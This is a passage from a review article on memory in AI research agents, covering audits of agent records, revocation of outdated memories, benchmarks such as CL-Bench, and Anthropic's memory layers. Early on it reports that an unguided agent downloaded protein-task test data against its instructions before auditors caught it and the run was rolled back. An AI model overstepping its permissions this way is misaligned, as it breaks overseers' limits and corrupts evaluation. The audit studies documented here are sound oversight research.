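The second task was to predict how mutations change the function of a protein. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of effects is perfect. DiscoveryAgent scored 0.551 when a scientist chose its hypotheses and 0.531 when it chose its own. These scores ranked second and third among 113 methods. The repeatedly prompted coding agent scored 0.530. That agent kept its files and logs but had no separate memories, so the result is not evidence that DiscoveryAgent's memory design helped on this task. The guided version's higher score is also hard to interpret, because that version used a stronger model to write code in most rounds.

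*DiscoveryAgent* reports no comprehensive ablations, because they would have been expensive, but it does test whether its records help people and other agents find mistakes. Besides the two memories, the system saves its complete state after every request, and "audit agents" can search these checkpoints. The researchers took 50 claims from a report on variable stars and falsified 25. An auditor using GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 without it. F1 combines the share of false claims the auditor caught with the share of its accusations that were correct. Scores were lower with records from Kosmos and the coding agent, often because the evidence was scattered across several files.

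In a trial with eight people, those with an audit agent found an average of 3.5 of the 36 errors planted in a paper, while those with only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25. The second group was not allowed to use AI, so the trial measures the combined value of the records and an AI assistant.

The checkpoints also let the researchers remove bad experience from memory. An auditor found that the unguided agent had downloaded test data for the protein task, against its instructions. The researchers went back to the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the download and resumed from there. A system that stored only the latest summary would have been harder to clean up, because later findings might have depended on the forbidden data.

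### One line of work at a time

| | AgentRxiv | Organon | DiscoveryAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | Full research reports | Every attempted program and its score, with notes in several forms | A merged report of findings, documentation of the code, and checkpoints |
| Who reads it | Any laboratory that searches the server | The main agent, which passes selected parts to workers | The director reads findings and the execution agent reads code notes; scientists and auditors can read everything |
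| What happens to failures | Laboratories that shared a server uploaded reports when they improved the score | The system keeps them, and workers sometimes repair them | They stay in the report of findings |
| Test of memory alone | With and without earlier reports | None | None |

Organon provides the best case for keeping failures. On one graphics-processor task, seven of its first eight programs failed because of a quirk in the evaluator, which recognised a certain kind of code only if the line that loads a software library was not indented. The agent kept the failed programs because they contained promising designs, which it would have lost if it had stored only its successes. After a worker moved that line, one of the programs ran 12.4 times as fast as the standard code.

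All three systems mostly carry knowledge forward within one line of work. The laboratories on AgentRxiv all pursued the same goal. Their best prompting method also helped on other problems. For example, it raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on US medical licensing exam questions from 74.9% to 81.6%. But Schmidgall and Moor did not test whether a laboratory could use the reports to do better research on a different question. DiscoveryAgent's studies covered subjects from stars to home insurance, and each accumulated its own findings.

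Organon begins every task with its original settings and an empty history, and Ahmed and colleagues leave the transfer of abilities between tasks to future work. With nothing carried over, the agent had to discover the evaluator's quirk separately in each of the three graphics-processor tasks it affected. On the second of these, the agent's first three programs all scored zero because of the quirk. One sentence in a semantic memory shared between tasks could have prevented most of these failures.

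## When stored facts conflict or go out of date

A note about the evaluator's quirk would be correct only until someone fixed the evaluator. Much of what a scientific agent stores can go out of date in the same way, because scientists correct measurements, change their analysis settings and abandon hypotheses. If the agent adds new facts without removing any, its memory will end up with old and new versions of the same fact. The agent's program can overwrite the old version, keep both, or move the old one to an archive that ordinary searches don't cover.

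### A short window and a growing profile

The system in *Episodic-Semantic Memory Architecture for Long-Horizon Scientific Agents* (Milosevic, 2026) overwrites old facts. It is for scientists who work with one assistant for months, for example on drug discovery. At each turn, the model receives the last 10 messages word for word and a profile summarising the project's hypotheses, datasets, settings and preferences. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, updates the profile in the background. Milosevic calls the 10 messages episodic memory and the profile semantic memory, but the messages are closer to working memory in the sense used here.

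The window stays the same length while the profile grows. In simulated biomedical conversations, the memory took up 414 tokens after 100 messages and 45,434 after 15,000, so it grew by

$$\frac{45{,}434 - 414}{15{,}000 - 100} = 3.02 \text{ tokens per message}$$

This agrees with the rate of 3.03 that Milosevic got by fitting a line to all the measurements. The raw conversation takes 12 to 15 tokens per message, so the profile is between a fifth and a quarter as long.

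The system can also hold more than 14,000 facts, or 125,000 tokens, but these figures come from a separate capacity test with isolated facts. At 3.03 profile tokens per message, a conversation would need about 41,000 messages to produce a profile that long, nearly three times as many as the longest simulation had.

Another synthetic test hid a single fact among filler messages. The memory stayed at about 180 tokens whether the conversation had 10 messages or 100,000, because there was nothing else worth storing, and accuracy never fell below 95%. In the simulated conversations, the researcher kept changing settings and revising hypotheses, and accuracy was between 70% and 85%. Each of these scores comes from only 20 questions, so the highest and lowest differ by three answers. The simulations may also be easier or harder than real work, since language models wrote the conversations.

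For comparison, GPT-4o given the full transcript scored 75% at 1,000 messages and 40% at 4,000. At 10,000 messages, the transcript was too long for its context window. Newer models can read a million tokens or more, enough for all 15,000 messages. Milosevic expects their accuracy to fall too as transcripts get longer, but did not test this.

### What overwriting loses

In one scenario, the researcher tightens the threshold for statistical significance from 0.05 to 0.01, and later to 0.001. GPT-4o-mini has instructions to replace a contradicted value with the most recent one, so the profile should end up containing only 0.001. That is enough to answer a question about the current threshold, but not to explain why an analysis from the first month found more genes.

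Milosevic tested both kinds of question, among others, and compared the system with a search that retrieves the five conversation passages most similar to the question. GPT-4o answered 20 questions of each type.

| Type of question | Window and profile | Search over the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Current values | 75% | 0% |
| Contradictory updates | 20% | 0% |
| Order of events | 20% | 0% |
| Several facts combined | 40% | 0% |
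| Early history | 30% | 75% |
| Long-term facts | 30% | 80% |

The search could not identify current values because passages about the old and new thresholds are equally similar to the question. Dating each passage might have fixed much of this, so the comparison puts search at a disadvantage.

Overwriting explains some of the window-and-profile system's trouble with older facts, but the profile also loses facts that nobody has contradicted. In a separate test on 15 short conversations, the profile was enough to answer only 24% of questions correctly, and having the larger GPT-4o write the profile made no difference. The system scored much higher in the long simulations, which Milosevic attributes to the window, because about three-quarters of the questions there were about recent messages.

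Replacing old values with recent ones also fails when a scientist moves back and forth between hypotheses, because the agent may later need a hypothesis it has overwritten.

All of these tests measure recall over one long exchange. The agent never had to use its memory on a new task, so the results don't show whether this design helps it adapt.

### When the old fact stays active

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues found in *TEPA* (2026) that keeping everything can be worse than having no memory. Their agent chose a tool for each of 160 tasks, and a hidden rule determined which tool worked. The tasks came in four phases of 40. The rule was stable in the first, changed slightly in the second, reversed in the third and returned in the last. A fixed script made the agent's choices so that differences in scores would come from memory, not from a language model's randomness.

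| Memory | Success during the reversal |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 21.0% |
| Replace the old entry after a new success | 21.0% |
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Clear the memory after a failure | 79.6% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

The results were almost the same when the agent ran real software on real files. It scored 20.3% when it kept everything, 29.8% with no memory and 95.0% with TEPA.

Replacement failed because the program recorded only successes. The agent kept choosing the old tool and failing, so it never had a new success to record.

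TEPA gives each memory a key, which identifies what the memory is about, and a value. It also counts the outcomes that support the value (*s*) and those that contradict it (*f*), and estimates the chance that the memory is still valid as

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The program revokes a memory if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes, or if fewer than 34% of recent outcomes support it, provided there have been at least three. The second condition is important for memories with a long record of success. After 20 successes, a memory would need 49 failures to bring *q* below 0.3, but only a few in a row to meet the second condition. A 95% success rate over 40 tasks means the agent failed only twice, on average, before it recovered.

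The agent no longer retrieves a revoked memory, but the program keeps it in an archive in case it becomes valid again. With revocation switched off, success during the reversal fell to 21.1%.

TEPA did better only during the reversal. Over all 160 tasks, it beat the memory that kept everything by 16.7 percentage points, or about 27 tasks. It gained about 30 tasks during the reversal, so it must have lost about three in the other phases, perhaps while it relearned the old tool.

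The method also depends on correct keys. Success during the reversal fell to 77.7% when 20% of the keys were wrong. In a test with changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tried out new memories before adopting them did no better overall than using no memory.

Zhou and colleagues also had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answer questions about facts that later statements had replaced. It scored 58.3% when the memory kept everything and 89.0% with TEPA, but it also scored 89.0% when new facts simply replaced old ones. TEPA's counts are therefore useful mainly when an agent has to infer from its own failures that something has changed. When the questions required several facts, the model scored 4% with TEPA and 8% when the memory kept everything.

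### How language models handle outdated facts

A language model can answer with an outdated fact even when its prompt also contains the current one and explains how to tell which is newer. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 74 questions. For each question, the model received four numbered statements, including the correct one, and was told that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered every question correctly when the other three statements were unrelated. When one of those three was the outdated version instead, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer was the outdated one.

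These results give rough values for a condition that Zhou and colleagues derive. Let ξ be the chance that an agent retrieves an outdated fact, η the chance that it then follows it, and *b* the benefit of the memories that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good if

$$\xi\eta > b$$

In the test by Poikarayil and colleagues, η was 0.55 for the first model and 0.12 for the second. Both models are small, and a stronger one might do better than either. The test may also exaggerate the problem, because many of the "outdated" facts were true in the real world and the updates were false. One false update, for example, was that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models may therefore have been relying on what they learned in training.

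A stronger model had a similar problem in *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark in which agents investigate natural hazards. An agent using GPT-5.5 scored 63.9 when it kept a long but limited history of its work, 58.6 when it kept everything, and 50.2 when it compressed the history heavily. With the full history, numbers the agent had already replaced could reappear in later calculations. With heavy compression, it often lost track of where a number came from. The tests used a subset of the tasks, so the difference between 63.9 and 58.6 could be due to chance.

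### Repeating a stored mistake

A record of a past run can be wrong from the start, and the agent may copy the error. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that retrieved their own earlier runs as examples. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified types of network attack. The more similar a new task was to the retrieved one, the more similar the agent's output was to the retrieved output, a pattern they call experience-following.

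Similar tasks often have similar answers, so this correlation alone doesn't prove the agents were copying. In a stronger test, researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced its own paths with correct ones, and performance improved immediately. When the agent saved every run, the gap between the two versions widened over time, because new runs copied errors from old ones and then became examples themselves.

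The researchers compared several rules for saving and deleting runs, using GPT-4o-mini for all three agents. The strict reviewer, a stand-in for a human expert, compared each run with the known answer. The other reviewer was a language model that did not have the answers. The deletion rule removed a record if the agent had retrieved it at least five times and the resulting runs had scored poorly on average.

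| Rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Save every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Save runs the language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, and delete unhelpful records | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Save runs the strict reviewer approves | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, and delete unhelpful records | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

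Saving every run was worse than saving nothing new, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. Deletion helped all three agents when the reviewer was reliable. When the language model was the reviewer, deletion made two of them worse, because the model sometimes misjudged runs and removed good examples. This is a serious limitation for research, where the correct answers aren't known in advance.

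Another rule deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved during the last few hundred tasks. With the strict reviewer, this rule cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering its accuracy. In science, this rule, like letting episodes fade, can remove records that are rarely used but still informative.

### A revised measurement

In a hypothetical case, a drug-discovery agent has stored an IC50 of 20 nanomolar for compound A. The IC50 is the concentration that halves an enzyme's activity, so a lower value means a more potent compound. The laboratory then discovers that its stock solution was ten times as concentrated as the label stated. Every test therefore used ten times as much compound as the agent assumed, and the correct IC50 is 200 nanomolar.

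Once a labelling error is confirmed, the new value should supersede the old one immediately. Waiting for several contradictions, as TEPA does, makes sense for a tool that occasionally fails, but is unnecessary here. For other disagreements, the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends first working out whether the cause is an error, a change over time or a difference in context.

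| What happened | What the agent should treat as current | What to do with the old entry |
|---|---|---|
| The stock solution had the wrong label | 200 nanomolar | Keep it as history, with the reason for the correction |
| Another laboratory measured 90 nanomolar at a different acidity | Both values, each with its conditions | Leave it active |
| The team tightened its significance threshold | The new threshold, for new analyses | Keep it as history, with the dates when it applied |
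| The sample was impure, and nobody has repeated the test | No value | Keep it as history, with a note that the laboratory withdrew it |
| The agent saved the same result twice | One copy | Delete the duplicate |

An agent could easily conclude, wrongly, from the impure sample that the compound is weak. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes how the theory of belief revision distinguishes withdrawing a belief from accepting its opposite. Here, the compound's potency is unknown until someone repeats the test.

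A program that uses keys will mistake the second laboratory's 90 nanomolar for a contradiction if the key is only "IC50 of compound A", so the key also has to include the acidity. *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026) likewise treats a value as replaced only if the new one has the same scope.

A correct and current result can still be the wrong one to use. Pan and Chen (2026), in *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision*, describe two notebooks that both report *p* = 0.03. The researcher chose the outcome in advance in one notebook but picked it from 20 outcomes in the other. The second result can therefore suggest a hypothesis but not confirm one. If the 20 outcomes were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one *p*-value of 0.03 or lower would be 1 − 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or 46%.

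Pan and Chen tested four small models on 64 types of decision where such background mattered. In one condition, a program worked out the relevant relationships for the models, such as whether two measurements were comparable. The models then made valid choices 9.2 to 18.8 percentage points more often than when they received a general graph of the same events. The researchers wrote the program's rules for these decisions, so an agent that had to work out the relationships itself would probably gain less.

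Keeping the old value also protects against a mistaken correction. *MoM* (2026) points out that overwriting makes a wrong update irreversible. If the label turned out to be right, the agent could restore 20 nanomolar from the history. The program must mark old values clearly, though. *TEM* (2026) describes a system that compares all stored versions of a fact before it retrieves any, and labels the older ones as historical. An old value therefore can't appear current just because the search missed the new one.

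When an agent corrects compound A's IC50, it also needs to recheck any conclusions it drew from the old value. It may have ranked compound A above compound B, whose IC50 is 50 nanomolar, and stored a rule that adding a chlorine atom increases potency. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording where each memory came from, so that a program can find the memories that depend on an outdated fact and re-evaluate them. The agent still has to recognise that a correction is relevant, and a message about the label on a bottle may not mention compound A's potency. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of indirect update.

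Existing research agents have not been shown to carry a retraction through to later findings. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found no demonstration of this in DeepScientist or EvoScientist, which both accumulate findings over long projects. Offline review between tasks could catch some of the findings that still rely on a retracted one.

The agent should delete very little. It can delete duplicates and any summaries it can rebuild from corrected records. It should also delete data it was never allowed to have, along with anything it derived from that data. It should keep the record of the run that produced the figure of 20 nanomolar, because facts and experiences need different update rules and the run still happened as recorded. Xiong and colleagues measured a benefit from deletion, but it came from no longer retrieving bad examples, and moving those examples to an archive would have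 had the same effect.

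## A benchmark that separates learning from ability

An agent can keep its stored facts correct and still not benefit from them on the next task. A high score doesn't show whether memory helped, because a capable model may solve a problem without remembering earlier ones. Scores may also rise over a series of problems only because the later ones are easier.

*Continual Learning Bench* (CL-Bench; Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) separates learning from ability by testing every agent twice on the same problems, once with its memory and once as a stateless baseline. The benchmark covers six fields.

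### Six sequences with something to learn

CL-Bench has 301 problems in six sequences, one for each field. The problems in a sequence share a hidden structure that the agent can discover only by working on them.

| Sequence | Problems | What the agent can learn | Score on each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio signals | 90 scans | Which frequencies transmitters use, even when they are silent | Overlap between the reported and true frequencies |
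| Disease | 20 analyses of five clinical studies | How patients' traits affect their survival | Information gained over giving every group the same average |
| Database | 40 questions | Unfamiliar table names, units and formats | Share of 15 exploratory queries left unused; 0 for a wrong answer |
| Sales | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates, and how products and cities interact | 1 minus the total error as a share of actual sales |
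| Software | 19 faults in two projects | Where the relevant code is and how to test it | Share of 40 steps saved; 0 for a failed repair |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent | Profit |

Asawa and colleagues list disease-outbreak forecasting among the benchmark's fields, but in the disease problems the model has to estimate patients' chances of survival. The disease is fictional, so a model can't have learned about it in training.

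In each sequence of problems, agents must start well below the maximum score, the problems must share a structure that training alone would not reveal, and early problems must provide information useful in later ones. These rules exclude sequences made by stringing together problems from existing benchmarks, since a strong enough model could solve those without learning anything. Two or three specialists also reviewed each sequence for realism.

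Some sequences change partway through. For example, after 20 database questions, a simulated migration adds a column of updated electronics prices but leaves the old column in place. An agent that relies on its earlier notes will then report outdated prices.

### The gain metric

Let $r_t^{sf}$ be the agent's score on problem *t* when it keeps its memory (stateful), and $r_t^{sl}$ its score on the same problem without memory (stateless). The gain on that problem, and the total over *N* problems, are

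$$g_t = r_t^{sf} - r_t^{sl}, \qquad g = \sum_{t=1}^{N} g_t$$

Here is an invented example with four database questions. An agent that uses 9 of its 15 queries and answers correctly scores 1 − 9/15 = 0.4.

| Question | Queries with memory | Score with memory | Queries without memory | Score without memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.4 | 9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.6 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
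| 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | | 0.65 | | 0.45 | 0.2 |

The total gain is 0.8. The third question is easier than the others, but this raises both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes the effect. A second agent that needed three queries for every question, with or without memory, would have a higher average score than the first agent, at 0.8, but a gain of zero.

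The fields use different units, so Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the most the agent could have gained:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{sf} - \bar{r}^{sl}}{r_{max} - \bar{r}^{sl}}$$

The bars denote averages over the sequence, and $r_{max}$ is the highest possible average score. In the example, the normalised gain is 0.2/0.55, or 36%. CL-Bench also reports a normalised reward, which measures how well the agent did overall. It uses the same formula, but the baseline for every system is the score of GPT-5.4 without memory.

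A normalised gain of 100% is out of reach in several fields. In the database sequence, the agent would have to answer even the first question without querying the database, which it would not yet have seen. An agent with a gain of 25% may therefore have learned more than a quarter of what a perfect learner could.

### Full history and memory systems

The simplest design that Asawa and colleagues tested keeps the full history of earlier problems in the context window, with no selection or summary unless the window overflows. They compared it with three memory systems:

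- With a *notepad*, the model rewrites its own notes at each turn and reads them at the next.
- *Mem0* automatically extracts memories from each step and retrieves the ten most relevant ones for the next.
- *ACE* keeps a playbook of advice and updates it after every problem.

They also tested two coding programs, Claude Code and Codex, which keep one long conversation and compress it as it grows. The table shows the average normalised gain across the six fields, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

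| Memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 6.2% ± 3.8 |
| Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 9.4% ± 3.0 |
| Mem0 | not tested | 20.2% ± 5.9 | not tested |
| ACE | not tested | 8.6% ± 2.5 | not tested |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 14.6% | not tested |

Sonnet 4.6 with full history had the highest gain and the highest normalised reward, 22.3%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history outperforms dedicated memory systems. The best overall result supports this, but full history did not have the largest gain with every model. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as full history and cost about the same, $18 for all six sequences. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad gained slightly more.

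Mem0 still had a lower normalised reward than full history with GPT-5.4 (15.1% compared with 20.1%) because its baseline without memory was weaker. ACE was the most expensive system, at $63, for a gain of less than 9%. These results are good evidence that agents often don't need an elaborate memory system when the history fits in the context window.

They also agree with the puzzle experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, where raw solutions worked better than rewritten lessons. A memory system has to select what to store before the agent sees the next problem, and then retrieve the right item later. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) found in simulated household and navigation tasks that old and new experiences compete for retrieval when the context window is limited, so an agent can fail to retrieve an old lesson that is still stored.

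### Radio signals and patient survival

The averages hide large differences between fields. The next table converts each system's total scores into normalised gains.

| System | Radio | Disease | Database | Sales | Software | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 7% | 25% | 71% | 23% | 3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | −13% | 44% | 65% | 6% | 7% |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 16% | 11% | 75% | 8% | −25% |
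| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 38% | −2% | 24% | 57% | 7% | −4% |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20% | −3% | 36% | 42% | 27% | −2% |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 17% | −48% | 19% | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 0% | 13% | 7% | 13% | 18% | 0% |

In the radio sequence, the agent maps which parts of a 168 MHz band are in use. Each scan lists only the signals present at that moment, and a transmitter may be silent for many scans. If *A* is the set of frequencies the agent reports and *B* the true set, the score is

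$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

with both sets measured in MHz. Suppose three transmitters use channels 18, 22 and 20 MHz wide, and the third is silent. An agent that reports only the two it can detect scores 40/60, or 0.67, while one that remembers the third from an earlier scan scores 1. The actual sequence has 13 channels. Five wide ones dominate the first 30 scans, four narrow ones start to appear between them in the next 30, and all 13 are active in the last 30.

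Every system averaged 0.22 on this sequence without memory, so a stronger model had no advantage until it could use earlier scans. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.51 with full history and 0.38 with Mem0, but stayed at 0.22 with ACE. Mem0 may have done worse than full history because it searches for memories relevant to the current scan, which contains nothing resembling a transmitter that has gone silent.

The disease sequence was much harder. The agent works through five studies and has to estimate survival after 12, 24 and 36 months for 36 groups of patients. Each study recruits an unrepresentative sample, measures different traits and uses its own column names. Some groups are defined by traits that the current study did not measure, so the agent has to combine evidence from several studies. The score is

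$$\overline{KL}_{\text{baseline}} - \overline{KL}_{\text{agent}}$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The baseline gives every group the current study's overall survival rate. A negative score means the agent did worse than that.

This sequence shows why CL-Bench needs both gain and reward. GPT-5.4 with full history had the highest total score, 0.957 bits, but it scored 0.994 without memory, so memory had not helped. Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, with its notepad raising its score from −1.579 to −0.784, but it still had the lowest score of all 12 systems.

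Specialists judged that an agent could learn the pattern behind the disease data, but no system learned much of it. One reason may be that the agent never finds out how accurate its estimates were. Snorkel AI, which helped create CL-Bench, says this kind of learning requires feedback. Without results from people or a purpose-built statistical method to compare against, it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the agents.

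Sales produced the largest gains, partly because an agent with memory can save each year's figures and fit its model to several years at once. Each year the agent receives only the previous year's figures from one store, and the company discards older data. Saving the figures is useful, but it is closer to keeping a dataset than to learning a general rule.

Memory sometimes greatly reduced an agent's poker winnings. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands without memory, but only 115 with a notepad. The opponents change during the sequence, so notes about one can mislead the agent about the next.

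### Overreacting to the latest result

Asawa and colleagues describe two recurrent failures. The first is overfitting to immediate observations, where the agent gives the latest result more weight than everything before it.

In one sales run, the agent received an overall score of 0.945 for its 75 forecasts and decided that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York. It then predicted nearly constant sales of about 228 a year. The next score was 0.936, and the agent decided it had underestimated the same product. Its new forecast began at 321 and grew by about 16% a year, reaching 580.

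The agent could not tell from the overall score which forecasts were wrong, and a difference of 0.009 was far too small to justify such a change. It had several years of evidence about demand in New York but overrode that evidence because of one number. A fixed rule about how much evidence a revision needs, like the one in TEPA, might have prevented this.

### Not using what is already stored

In the second failure, the agent has relevant knowledge but does not apply it. By the 15th analysis in the disease sequence, one agent had seen studies that recorded family history, a protein ratio and scores on cognitive tests. The current study did not record these traits, which defined 28 of the 36 groups. The agent concluded that those groups belonged to another study's format and "don't apply here". It gave all 28 the same three survival rates and scored 0.005 bits, barely better than the baseline.

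The agent's notes contained useful material from the earlier studies, and it had consulted its notes before. It did not recognize that it should use them here. Better storage would not have fixed this, but an instruction to check earlier studies for missing traits might have.

To see when learning occurs, Asawa and colleagues also split each system's gain into two parts. *Stability* is the gain on the first problem after the conditions change, when the agent has only older experience to use. *Plasticity* is the gain on later problems, once it has seen the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability but adapted less well to new information. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full history, had almost no stability, so their gains came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. The stability figures are based on few problems. Only three of the 90 radio scans begin a new stage,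 and one of those is the first scan, when the agent has nothing to remember.

### Newer models

The public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same 12 systems in late November 2026. Its newest models were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, although the company's leaderboards for other benchmarks already included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The average gains on the leaderboard differ somewhat from those in the paper. Full history and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, are tied at 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0, a dedicated memory system, now leads with a gain of 22.4%, compared with 18.9% for full history, though full history still has the higher reward.

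*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* compared persistent and reset agents on machine-learning problems and included newer models. On a 100-point scale, memory raised Sonnet 4.6's final score by 7.6 points but lowered those of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol by 0.9 and 0.8. The two stronger models had less to gain because they already scored about 80 without memory, compared with 70 for Sonnet. Memory still helped both find good solutions sooner. A current model might therefore gain less on CL-Bench than Sonnet 4.6 did, except in fields such as radio monitoring, where ability can't replace information from earlier scans.

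### AgentCL: controlling what can be reused

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), also published in June, examines how much the choice of tasks affects such tests. It uses problems in coding, in-depth research, and language and reasoning. A *compositional* stream arranges the tasks so that an agent can reuse solutions, evidence or methods from earlier ones. For instance, an early task might be to write a function that a later program needs. In a *naive* stream, nothing guarantees that earlier work will be useful.

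Shu and colleagues test for interference, the harm that irrelevant experience does, by having agents go through tasks a second time and attempt held-out tasks that were not in the stream. If an agent does worse the second time, its newer memories may be interfering with older ones. If memory makes it do worse on held-out tasks, the agent may be applying lessons where they don't belong.

Compositional streams separated good memory designs from poor ones much more clearly than naive streams did. Gains on naive streams and held-out tasks were often small, and memory sometimes made performance worse. The clearer separation supports building CL-Bench around shared structure, but an agent can score well on CL-Bench, where past work is sure to be relevant, and still do badly when it has to judge relevance for itself.

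*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) links 100 subtasks in each of five fields. It likewise found that working through them in order generally helped, but the benefit varied widely by model and field.

### Longer histories and ordinary work

Each of the six CL-Bench sequences stays within one field. The largest changes are from one software project to another or from one clinical study to the next, so the results don't show whether a lesson from radio monitoring could help with epidemiology. The sequences are also short compared with months of laboratory work, and short sequences favour keeping the full history.

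*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini et al., 2026) tested longer histories on tasks not designed to reward memory. In one experiment, agents repaired up to 40 software faults in a single session. With a context window of 200,000 tokens and summaries of older material, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as when they started each task afresh. With a larger window that held up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, scores fell by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro.

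Keeping the full history can therefore work best for a few dozen related problems but poorly for a much longer session. Summarizing very often also caused problems. When Froger and colleagues shrank the window to 32,000 tokens on a test of personal assistants, two models had to regenerate information that the summaries had dropped.

The agents also reused their own mistakes. One wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then used it again on later tasks. Across the experiment, runs whose scripts had a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything. Harder tasks might account for some of that difference, since the researchers did not assign the scripts at random.

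### What a fair test must hold constant

Comparing an agent with its own stateless baseline is a good start, but the two versions must differ only in memory. A fair test should hold the following constant:

- *The model and the agent's program.* For SimSkill, the version with empty stores was a fairer baseline than plain Claude Code.
- *The problems and the feedback.* Both versions should attempt the same problems, and the agent should learn only from feedback it would have in real use. ChemAgent's growing library, which relied on an answer key, failed this condition.
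- *Time and attempts.* In one series from *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, the final advantage of memory shrank as the time limit rose from 15 minutes to an hour. ArcMemo's advantage also shrank when the agent could retry.
- *The amount of extra text.* A control group should receive unrelated notes of similar length.
- *The past runs.* Two memory designs should start from the same records.
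- *The judging.* The judge should not have written the memory or know which version produced an answer.

For the chemist's agent, this would mean at least four conditions: no memory, unrelated notes, the full records of past calculations, and the memory system under test. The test problems should include both metals, where a smaller mixing fraction helps, and semiconductors, where it hurts. The comparison should also include the time and money spent building the memory.

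The test also has to be large enough. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of problems without memory and 70% with it. With 40 separate problems in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{40} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{40}} = 0.106$$

so the 10-point gain is no larger than the noise. It would take about 180 problems per condition to make the gain twice the standard error. Using the same problems in both conditions can reduce that number, but problems in a sequence are not independent, since one false note early on can spoil many later answers. Froger and colleagues therefore calculate their uncertainty from whole sequences instead of single tasks.

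Repeated runs also matter because reliability can fall even when the average success rate barely changes. GPT-5.4's average success rate on the software faults fell by only 0.2 points in the long sessions with summaries, but the share of faults it repaired in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

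## Anthropic's experiments on what agents should remember

CL-Bench measures how much an agent gains from its memory, but not what the agent chose to store. Anthropic's researchers also looked at the memory files themselves. *The components of agent memory*, which Anthropic published on 6 November 2026, starts from the problem that a model must decide what to remember before it knows what it will work on next. A saved rule is useful only if the same pattern comes up again, and a saved fact only if a later session can rely on it without checking. Anthropic therefore has its models take notes as they work and revise them later, when they have seen more.

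### Four layers and an offline review

Anthropic defines memory as what an agent learns from experience and keeps between sessions, each of which starts with an empty context window. This excludes weight changes and the summaries a model writes to continue a long conversation. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the work, describes the four layers of memory. The last column gives the nearest equivalent in the terms used here.

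| Layer | Contents | How a later session uses it | Nearest kind of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The full record of requests, actions and results | Searches them, or rereads them to check what happened | Episodic |
| Notes | Observations, rules and plans that the model chose to save | Opens the relevant files | Mostly semantic |
| Wiki | Pages on each topic, with links between them | Follows the links to what it needs | Semantic |
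| Session-start text | A short text that the agent's program always loads | Has it in the context window from the beginning | Semantic or procedural |

"Dreaming" is Anthropic's name for consolidation between sessions. A model rereads the transcripts and notes, corrects mistakes, merges duplicates, builds the wiki and selects what goes into the session-start text. The name comes from how the brain replays recent experiences during sleep, but the experiments don't test whether the two processes work alike. SimSkill's maintenance procedure also merges and corrects stored items, but it mainly compares them with one another, while dreaming compares them with the original record.

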